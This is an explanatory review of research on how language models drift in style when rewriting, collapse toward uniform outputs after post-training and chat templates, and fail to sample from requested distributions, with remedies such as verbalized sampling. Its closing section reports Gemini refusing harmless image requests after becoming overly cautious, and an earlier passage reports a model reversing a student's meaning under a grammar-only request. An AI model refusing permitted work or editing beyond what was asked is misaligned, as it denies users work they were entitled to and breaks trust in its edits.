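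The untrained model's 0.147 also makes it look better than it is, because it returned the source text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests (13.2 per cent), and an unchanged text has no side effects. If those copies scored zero, its other rewrites averaged about 0.169, slightly worse than the trained model, which never copied. The untrained model's miscalibration was 0.986, close to the 1 it would have scored by copying every text. So training mostly taught the model to make the requested change, and the proportion of side effects stayed about the same.

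Chang and colleagues also report that training gave the model more independent control of the two attributes. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 for requests that followed the usual pattern and 0.330 for those that went against it. After training, they were 0.322 and 0.317. The gap closed mainly because the model did worse on the easier requests, which followed the usual pattern.

Some individual rewrites did improve. On the Reddit post, the trained model still used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which offset their effect on reading difficulty. But when the trained model had to make a news article about the singer Natalia Kills much more informal, it filled the text with "like" and "totally", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The formula therefore rates the chatty version nearly three school grades higher than the original,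 although few readers would find it harder. Some of the measured side effects come from the formulas, and a model rewarded by a formula can learn habits that editors would not want.

### Later models on code and essays

The newest models in this comparison date from 2025. Later work has tested newer ones on related tasks, without repeating the same measurements.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest change that would satisfy the request, which nobody knows for a paragraph of prose. They measured how much more of the code each working repair changed than necessary, on a scale where 1 would be a complete rewrite. The excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings. One function needed only one changed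 line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

Asking the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the excess in all 50 cases, to an average of 0.131, and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 at a high reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 already made small edits and hardly changed. Larger models again did not reliably produce less excess. Among Qwen2.5-Coder models, it rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

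This clause had a far larger effect than the ban on other changes had on Llama 3.1 8B. The difference is more likely due to the task than to newer models alone, since the clause helped small open models too. A model can obey the clause by doing less, but it has to change the text to make prose harder. If the long words that raise the difficulty also raise the formality, the model has to make a second change to bring the formality back down.

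The drift is stronger in essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with expert comments on each one. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. Both changes raise the formality score that Chang and colleagues used. When the students revised their own essays after receiving the same comments, their use of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 per cent.

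Rewriting could also change the meaning. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When asked only to correct the grammar, the Haiku model wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. The three models are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, so the evidence on the strongest 2026 models comes from code.

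Newer models can sometimes control two styles separately when the prompt specifies both. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked open models to write at five levels of formality and had GPT-4.1 compare the results. For arguments by an 11-billion-parameter Llama, the correlation between the requested order of formality and GPT-4.1's ranking was 0.92. It fell to 0.41 when the prompt also set a random level of assertiveness. For Qwen3-14B, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.94.

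Other pairs of styles were harder to control together. Gemma 3 12B controlled the clarity of its stories well when the prompt set only clarity (a score of 0.92), but its clarity score fell to 0.29 when the prompt also set politeness. These scores are more lenient than steering error because they measure only the order of the five texts, not how far apart they are.

### Why the two attributes move together

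Chang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect a correlation in ordinary writing. Texts that are hard to read, such as contracts and journal articles, are usually formal too. A model trained to predict text learns that formal words are likely to appear alongside difficult ones, so when a user asks for harder prose, it tends to produce the most common kind, which is formal. An earlier workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* (Chang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024), had already described side effects as correlations between what a user requests and other changes in the output.

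This explains why requests that go against the usual pattern have larger errors, but a link within English itself would also explain it. The formality score counts nouns as formal and pronouns as informal, and nouns generally have more syllables, which raises the reading grade. In the Reddit post, Llama 3.1 8B replaced "i know x from high school" with a phrase containing "an acquaintance", which raised both scores. The trained model's short sentences show that the two scores don't have to rise together in English, though a writer has to work to raise one without the other.

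Chang and colleagues ran a small check on where the correlations come from. They measured the attributes of many rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, subtracted the values predicted from the source text and the request, and looked at how the remainders varied together. Several attributes that rose together in the source texts moved in opposite directions in the remainders. They conclude that the model itself contributes to the entanglement. The check makes it unlikely that the model simply carried over correlations from the source texts. But it provides little evidence about correlations learned in training, because it compared the rewrites with the source texts, not the training data.

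Post-training is another possible cause. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the styles of human and machine texts, and a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the human ones. Some texts by an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 fell at nearly the same point on the style scales. A model with a default style like this would move any text towards it, whatever the user asked for. That fits the essay results better than a learned correlation does, because the essays became more formal after a request for minimal edits, which names no attribute that formality could be correlated with.

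A request for easier prose should make a text less formal if the cause is a learned correlation between difficulty and formality, but should leave it formal if the cause is a formal house style. Rewriting a text twice could help distinguish the two explanations. *RATE* (2024), which studies the models that score answers during training, has a language model change one attribute of a text and then change it back, to expose edits that nobody requested. A similar test here would have a model make a text harder and then easier again, and check whether the formality falls in the second rewrite.

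### Whether readers would object

Someone who asks for harder prose may well expect it to be more formal, in which case the target shouldn't hold formality fixed. Chang and colleagues also measure how much a rewrite differs from the source text, rather than from other rewrites the model might have produced, which is the baseline problem described in the first section.

This objection has little force against the main results. The prompt explicitly ruled out other changes, so nothing in it suggested that the user wanted them. In the requests with the largest errors, the user had named both attributes, and a request for harder but less formal prose can't be read as a wish for more formality. It is also sometimes reasonable to go against the usual pattern. A landlord's notice to tenants, for example, should be both formal and easy to read.

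The even sampling of goals is a better reason for caution. Chang and colleagues found real requests about all four attributes in public chat logs, but they did not count how often each combination occurred. Their averages therefore measure how well models cover the range of possible requests. Ordinary users mostly ask for common combinations and may run into fewer problems.

Writers' own views are less clear. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without the model rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied. However, the heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about their voice from the start.

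The value of a broad edit also depends on the draft. Using computed measures of style, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* that language models brought the weakest abstracts up to average but made strong ones worse. Some of that would happen with almost any edit, because extreme scores tend to move towards the middle. But making the models follow human editing patterns lowered the quality of their edits, so a narrower edit is not necessarily better for a weak draft.

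## The chat template: markers that reduce the variety of stories and news

When someone asks a chatbot to make a paragraph harder to read, the software wraps the conversation in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template is a fixed pattern of role markers and special tokens that separates the messages and labels their senders. Llama 3's template begins with a marker for the start of the text, followed by a header containing the word "user", the request, a marker that ends the message, and a header containing the word "assistant". The model continues the text from there. The template makes the model's stories and news reports more alike, even though it specifies no topic or style.

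### Why the markers act like an instruction

A base model continues the text it receives. After "Please write a news about a random topic", it might produce a news report, but it might also add more requirements or a second request, because ordinary documents contain all of these. In post-training, developers usually wrap the examples in the same markers, with a helpful answer after the assistant header, so the model learns to make such answers very likely there. The template therefore adds an unstated request to answer as the assistant, and it can also make other patterns in the training answers more likely, such as their usual topics.

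In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured the chat template's own effect by sending the same requests to post-trained models with and without the template. An experiment that varies another instruction but always uses the template can't detect this effect.

### Random news in two formats

The five models were Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 mini, all small and open. Each did nine tasks. Three drew on everyday knowledge, three involved completing a story, and three asked for news, travel recommendations or book recommendations. For one test, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 headlines in each format with the request "Please generate a random news". The headlines covered sports, health, politics and other fields when the template was absent, but were overwhelmingly about science when it was used.

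For the stories and the everyday knowledge, the researchers drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts. A separate model converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a vector. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the score is the average distance over all pairs and prompts.

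For news, travel and books, GPT-4o gave each answer one label, such as its topic or title, and the score is based on the entropy of the labels. The stated formula divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of labels, which caps the score at 1. But in the five-model comparison, every travel and books score is above 1, so at least those scores must have been calculated another way. They are only useful for comparisons within a task.

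| Task (template / bare request) | Llama 3 8B | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence stories (ROCStory) | 0.19 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.18 / 0.37 |
| News | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Books | 1.49 / 4.03 | 4.45 / 4.83 | 4.30 / 4.09 |

The bare request gave more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, including all 15 story comparisons, where the score rose by 18 to 122 per cent. If the book scores are plain entropies in natural logarithms, Llama's variety rose from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely books to about 56.

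The four exceptions were Qwen's news, Qwen's books, Llama's sentences built from given words, and Tulu's travel recommendations. Qwen is a less clean test because its template includes a system prompt that calls the model a helpful assistant, so removing the template also removed that prompt.

### Special tokens or the idea of a dialogue

Yun and colleagues removed the template in steps to find out which part of it matters, testing three of the models on three tasks.

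| Version | What surrounds the request |
|---|---|
| Full template | The model's own markers and role names |
| Fake template | Made-up markers in the same places |
| Minimal dialogue | Only the plain words "user" and "assistant" as labels |
| Bare request | Nothing |

Replacing or removing the special tokens raised variety only modestly. Even with plain labels, variety stayed well below the level of the bare request. The exact tokens therefore matter less than the sign that an assistant's turn comes next. The experiment doesn't show whether the role names or the layout provide that sign, because the fake templates kept words such as "user" and "bot".

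The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution, which the researchers computed at each of the first 50 steps for 128 requests. The difference was largest early on. Low entropy at the start can strongly affect the whole text, because the opening words of a news report usually determine its subject. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied in both formats, but much less so with the template. The gap persisted in larger versions of Qwen3.

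### What models write when nobody names a topic

Removing the template doesn't give a neutral baseline. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) had 16 post-trained open models from four families continue 36 short openings without a template. The openings named no subject. Some were phrases such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down.", and others were only punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts, and GPT-OSS-120B sorted all 256,000 by field.

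The texts covered a wide range of fields, but each model family had clear preferences. Programming (27.1 per cent) and mathematics (24.6 per cent) made up 51.7 per cent of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, compared with 22.7 per cent for Qwen and 19.9 per cent for DeepSeek. Llama wrote literary text most often (9.1 per cent). Religious text made up 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek's output and less than 0.05 per cent of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that its training included a lot of exam material.

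GPT-OSS-120B labelled the texts and was also one of the models studied, so the researchers had Gemini and Claude models relabel about an eighth of the texts. All three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's output in programming and mathematics, although they agreed on the exact field for only 63 per cent of the texts. An opening can also favour a subject without naming it. Phrases like "This article presents," led to more texts about medicine and biology.

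These preferences are a problem for any experiment that treats the bare prompt as the model's natural state. If an added instruction raised the share of stories about programmers in GPT-OSS's output, it may have introduced that subject, or it may have weakened whatever was suppressing a subject the model already favoured. Preferences are also a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2 per cent of the time, but it is not necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks.

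With the template, models often responded to the same openings with a short question about what the user wanted, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" That is a sensible reply to an incomplete message, and it shows how much a chatbot's ordinary behaviour depends on the template. In a smaller test, Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

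### Where mode collapse arises in training

The river and the weaver are a small example of mode collapse, named after the modes of a distribution, the answers that come up especially often. The template can trigger this behaviour, but post-trained models also write less varied stories without it.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They gave five small models 53 story ideas from a Reddit forum, along with the first 20 tokens of human stories to keep the base models on task. The base models wrote the most varied stories. The post-trained versions wrote less varied stories with the same plain prompt, and adding the template reduced the variety further in nearly every comparison.

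Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. A final stage of reinforcement learning may reward answers that a program can check.

The evidence is mixed on which training stage reduces variety most. In the OLMo and OLMo 2 models that Peeperkorn and colleagues examined, DPO caused the largest loss. Karouzos and colleagues found that the answer depends on the training data. In their study, Olmo 3 Think, which learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, kept only 38 per cent of the base model's variety after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over 15 tasks. The later stages hardly changed that.

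The Instruct model, which had broader training data, kept 62 per cent of the variety after supervised fine-tuning, 39 per cent after DPO and 34 per cent at the end. Supervised fine-tuning restored some variety because it started from the already narrow Think model. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent.

The choice of measure can also change which training stage appears responsible for the loss of variety. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from four stages of training continue published short stories. Across continuations of different *New Yorker* stories, the variance in style fell most at supervised fine-tuning, from 6 times the human level to 0.84 times. Among repeated continuations of one story, it fell only to 0.83 of the base model's level at that stage, but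 to about 0.4 after DPO. The second measure is closer to an output distribution as defined earlier, since it holds the prompt fixed. Part of the drop at supervised fine-tuning may come from the template, which the researchers used for the tuned models but not for the base model.

Several training methods can narrow a model's outputs. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all made that side dominate the default answers. They also made the models worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly asked for it, so a user can't count on an instruction to undo the narrowing.

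Larger models are not safer either. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, collected stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. They labelled features such as genre, location and the main character's name, and averaged the entropies. Among base models, the larger ones told more varied stories. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones told less varied stories. The researchers' explanation is that a larger model fits the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. (Another suggested cause, the preference of human raters for familiar text, comes up in the next section.)

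### Models that are too varied

Most of these studies compare a post-trained model with its base model. The results can look different when people are the standard. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

```
collision ratio  =  P(two model answers match) / P(two human answers match)
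```

A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied, which the researchers call over-dispersion. For example, if people's answers are split evenly among four options, two people give the same answer a quarter of the time. If a model's answers are split evenly between only two options, two of its answers match half the time, so its ratio is 2.

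The study covered two Gemma and two Qwen models, all instruction-tuned. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers compared solutions to coding problems by structural similarity. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than those by human programmers, while programs from both Qwen models were more varied, with ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models.

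The evidence that models produce too much variety in code is weaker than the evidence that they produce too little in survey answers. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the model's programs only had to be valid Python, so wrong answers may explain some of the extra variety. One model's ratio is also based on only 986 of the 2,647 problems. Still, the result shows why having less variety than its base model doesn't prove that a model is too uniform.

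Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. On the surveys, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model's typical ratio within 10 per cent of the human level. Very small training sets could move ratios further from 1, though, and pushed the smaller Qwen model to 2.22 on one survey. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model's answers if the examples are numerous and as varied as the target. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that broader data restored some of the variety that narrower data had removed.

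### Is the extra variety just worse writing?

Text produced without the template may be more varied because more of it is bad or off task. If a model answers a request for news with a recipe, both of the scores that Yun and colleagues used go up, since neither measures whether an answer fits the request.

Their own results give this objection some support. On 805 questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, answers produced with the template got higher scores from a scoring model than answers to the bare request. Kwon and Zou found that 6.8 per cent of their texts without a template degenerated into long repetitions, with rates from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. They cut off the repetitive part before labelling the topics, so the repetition can't explain the range of topics they found.

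However, a model trained with the template could give worse answers without it simply because the format is unfamiliar. To test this, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one with the template and one with plain requests. The table gives variety scores for three tasks and the percentage of correct answers for three others.

| Task | Trained and used with template | Trained with template, used without | Trained and used without |
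|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, variety | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Longer stories, variety | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Five-sentence stories, variety | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| Format instructions (IFEval) | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 16% | 30% | 13% |

The model in the last column, which was never given a template, was more varied than the model in the first column on eight of the nine variety tasks and scored higher on AlpacaEval. So greater variety doesn't have to reduce general helpfulness.

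Dropping the template raised the variety of the five-sentence stories by 0.11, but the model trained on plain requests kept less than a third of that gain. The rest may well have come from using an unfamiliar format. On the longer stories, it kept about four fifths of the gain. These figures come from one small model, so the exact shares could differ in other models.

Other comparisons also suggest that removing the template doesn't always make the text worse. Peeperkorn and colleagues report that the template lowered both the quality and the variety of their stories, though they measured quality by statistical closeness to human stories, not by readers' opinions. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the template lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on a sample of 200 maths questions. But Yun's model solved fewer maths problems without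 the template, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

The objection is stronger against base models. Springer and colleagues note that many of their base models' outputs were poor or off topic. In the *New Yorker* continuations, Li, Zhu and colleagues found conflict in 47 per cent of the base model's sentences, compared with about 20 per cent in the human text. Post-training lowered the share to 7.5 per cent, well below the human level. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, a judge model chose the post-trained stories over the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time.

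Comparing two stories at a time can't reveal that a model keeps writing the same good story. This repetition matters more for some tasks than for others. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that models used a narrower range of algorithms than human programmers, but their code was more often correct and efficient. The models' book reviews were overwhelmingly positive, even for books that had divided human readers. Each review might seem reasonable on its own, but someone who read ten reviews of such a book would get the wrong idea of how it was received.

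## Asking for variety or for random choices

When a model's answers are too similar, the obvious remedy is to ask for variety or tell the model to choose at random. Such a request is about the distribution of outputs. One reply can show that a model followed a request for a sad story, but not whether it says "A" 70 per cent of the time.

### Always the likelier option

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o in 200 separate calls to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent probability. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they told it to answer 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 in every call.

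To choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, a model only has to give A a probability of 0.7, because the software already draws each token at random. Without any percentages in the prompt, GPT-4o favoured A by odds of about 665 to 1. Asking for a 70/30 split should have made B more common, but it raised the odds in favour of A to about 2.5 million to 1. Getting a 70/30 split from those odds would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

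Plain requests for random numbers failed too. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls for a number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97 per cent of calls for a number from 1 to 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o chose 37 about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in every call. GPT-5.4 did much better, giving 59 different numbers in 200 calls, but a fair generator would average about 87.

### Ten prompts for the same five targets

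Jang and colleagues then tried to correct GPT-4o's answers through the prompt. The targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three ways of spreading answers over the numbers 1 to 5. They scored each prompt by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and observed shares. This equals the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so a model that always picks the 70% option scores 0.30 on the 70/30 choice.

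| Prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's own skewed results | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| The same results described as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Naming mode collapse and asking the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
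| Drawing a number between 0 and 1 and converting it | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers in one reply | 0.03 |
| Stating the probabilities, with an outside program making the draws | 0.03 |

The last two prompts scored about as well as a true random generator would in 200 draws. None of the other corrections came close, and some of their effects went in opposite directions. Naming the bias cut the distance on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125 but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on one of the number targets. Silent reasoning helped mainly with the coin.

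The conversion prompt failed even though its procedure is correct. For the 70/30 choice, the model writes a random number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is below 0.7. GPT-4o followed this rule every time, but its "random" numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On two of the number targets, its answer usually didn't match the number it had written.

The list prompt works because the model describes the target distribution through examples, not because it chooses at random. GPT-4o wrote nearly the same list in nearly the same order in every call, and for the coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. A program that kept only the first item of each list would again get nearly the same answer every time.

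Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. Their lists missed the targets by at most 0.05, while their single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests.

### Do raters prefer the familiar?

Post-training makes the gap worse. In three families of small models, the base versions missed the targets by about 0.20 on average and the instruction-tuned versions by 0.34 to 0.54. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this narrowing to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the ratings typicality bias, and write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

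```
r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x) + ε(x)
```

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, p_base is its probability under the base model (a stand-in for how typical it is), α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. Preference training typically maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best solution is known to be the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Inside that exponential, the bias term turns into another power of p_base, which gives

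```
p_tuned(y | x)  ∝  p_base(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ),     γ = 1 + α/β
```

When several answers are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative shares. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the shares become 92, 7 and 1 per cent. A mild preference for the familiar can nearly eliminate the other jokes if the penalty β is small. Skobelev and colleagues point out that even a perfectly estimated reward keeps the bias, so more ratings would not help.

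To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score, and the estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time, though in one of these GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

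Part of the estimated α could reflect real quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more useful. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

Typicality bias can't be the only cause, because supervised fine-tuning also narrows a model's answers, before the model is trained on any preference data. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the lost variety in poems.

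### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which uses the model's ability to describe a distribution. The prompt asks for five responses in one reply, each with a text and a numerical probability. It also tells the model to sample either from the full distribution or from its tails, for instance only responses with a probability below 0.10.

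The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore gets the most typical joke, a request for five gets a list, and a request for jokes with probabilities gets a description of a distribution, which could match the base model's. Zhang and colleagues' proof shows only that such a description can represent the base distribution if the model writes the right probabilities. In one check, the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 gave for naming each US state were close to how often the states appear in a large training corpus.

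In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. When asked directly for a joke about cars five times, a model gave the same pun about a fork in the road each time, while verbalized sampling produced five different jokes. Three directly requested stories with the opening "Without a goodbye," all began with a woman called Elara disappearing. The same name dominated the made-up biographies in the first section.

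People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieved nearly all of the gain for jokes, about a third for poems and almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage for verbalized sampling over a plain list on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the paper's own list prompt reached 92.8 per cent coverage, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6 per cent. Most of that difference probably comes from parts of the prompts other than the request for probabilities, since a version of the second prompt without probabilities scored 76.3 per cent.

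More varied answers can also be more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions each and fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8 per cent without fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6 per cent after fine-tuning on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3 with questions from plain lists and 36.1 with questions from verbalized sampling.

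The method takes longer because it generates five responses instead of one. It also lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, which gained less variety too. Having the model reason first avoided the quality loss in larger models. The tail option introduces its own skew because it asks for five responses that each have a probability below 0.10. Together they cover less than half of the distribution, and they leave out the most common answers by design. That may suit a novelist looking for ideas, but it would misrepresent the ordinary range of answers to a question.

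### A random string as the starting point

Some uses need a single answer per call, such as a move in a game. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, have the model make its own randomness in three steps:

1. Write a complex, random-looking string.
2. Turn the whole string into a choice, with the working written out.
3. Give the answer.

A common way to do the second step is to add the characters' numerical codes and keep the remainder after a division. For example, if the string is "k7Qz" and the choice is 70/30 between A and B, the codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 10 leaves 5. Remainders from 0 to 6 mean A, so the answer is A. With a 9 in place of the 7, the sum is 367, the remainder is 7 and the answer is B.

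The model's strings are not truly random, but adding up the codes of many characters removes most of the bias. Suppose a coin flip depends on whether the sum is even, and each character's code is even 75 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With two characters the sum is even 62.5 per cent of the time, with four 53.1 per cent, and with ten 50.05 per cent. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters that are not too biased. Another of their theorems allows each character to depend on earlier ones, if the model uses a suitable hash function instead of a sum.

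This explains why their method can work where Jang and colleagues' conversion prompt failed. That prompt relied on one number, so GPT-4o's bias toward certain numbers carried over to the answer. A string spreads the random draw over many tokens, and the remaining step is arithmetic with one right result.

The table gives total variation distances for samples of 100 answers. The nine-way target assigned 36 per cent to one option and 8 per cent to each of the other eight.

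| Model and prompt | 30/70 choice | Nine-way choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, random string | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain request | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1, random string | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| True random generator | 0.04 | 0.13 |

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, came close to a real random generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, it roughly broke even when it used a string to choose its moves, but lost when it didn't.

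The length of the string affects how biased the choices are. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1's distance was 0.45 with 8 characters and 0.14 with about 24, but it rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked for 128, probably because the model makes more mistakes on longer sums. Bias also returns when a model takes a shortcut and uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B began 947 of 1,000 strings with a 7, and in 50 replies it based a coin flip on the first character alone. The string began with 7 in 45 of those replies, and 43 came out tails. Very small models can do worse with the method than without it. For example, Qwen3-1.7B became much more biased on a fair coin.

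For open-ended tasks, a model can use the string to choose parts of its answer. DeepSeek-R1 often built a template for creative requests and filled in its elements using different pieces of the string. On a test called NoveltyBench, it answered each question eight times. An average of 4.70 answers were distinct when the prompt only told it to vary them, and 6.19 with a string. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 5.57, with a slightly higher score for usefulness. On naming tasks, the string and the higher temperature gave equal variety, but the names produced with the string scored lower for usefulness (6.62 against 7.75).

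An outside source of randomness helps because even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can give different answers if each prompt contains a different string. With strings from an ordinary random generator, DeepSeek-R1 gave 6.00 distinct answers, nearly as many as with strings it generated itself. The number was lower, at 5.72, when the model could call a random-number tool, partly because it often called the tool incorrectly. Models that are better at using tools should have this problem less often. For a fixed set of options with known probabilities, the simplest method is to let a program make the draw, as in the last of Jang and colleagues' prompts.

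### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google had the opposite problem. Early that month, it had added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini. Gizmodo (2024) describes historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal by Gemini to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics such as Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February.

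The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan acknowledged in the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the model to refuse to depict any particular group.

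Some people outside the company inferred that Gemini was secretly adding words about ethnicity or gender to users' requests before drawing the pictures. Raghavan's explanation refers to tuning, which could mean further training, a standing instruction or rewritten requests. Any of these could have produced the pictures, so we can't tell from them which Google used. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that Google took the feature back for internal testing and warned that it might still produce inaccurate results.

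The first section defined S as the set of answers that satisfy a request. For a picture of someone walking a dog, S includes many kinds of people, so variety is reasonable. For a picture of a historically accurate Viking, S excludes most of them. Gemini varied its pictures so much that some fell outside S, while GPT-4o, when asked for a random number, gave answers within S but repeatedly gave the same one.

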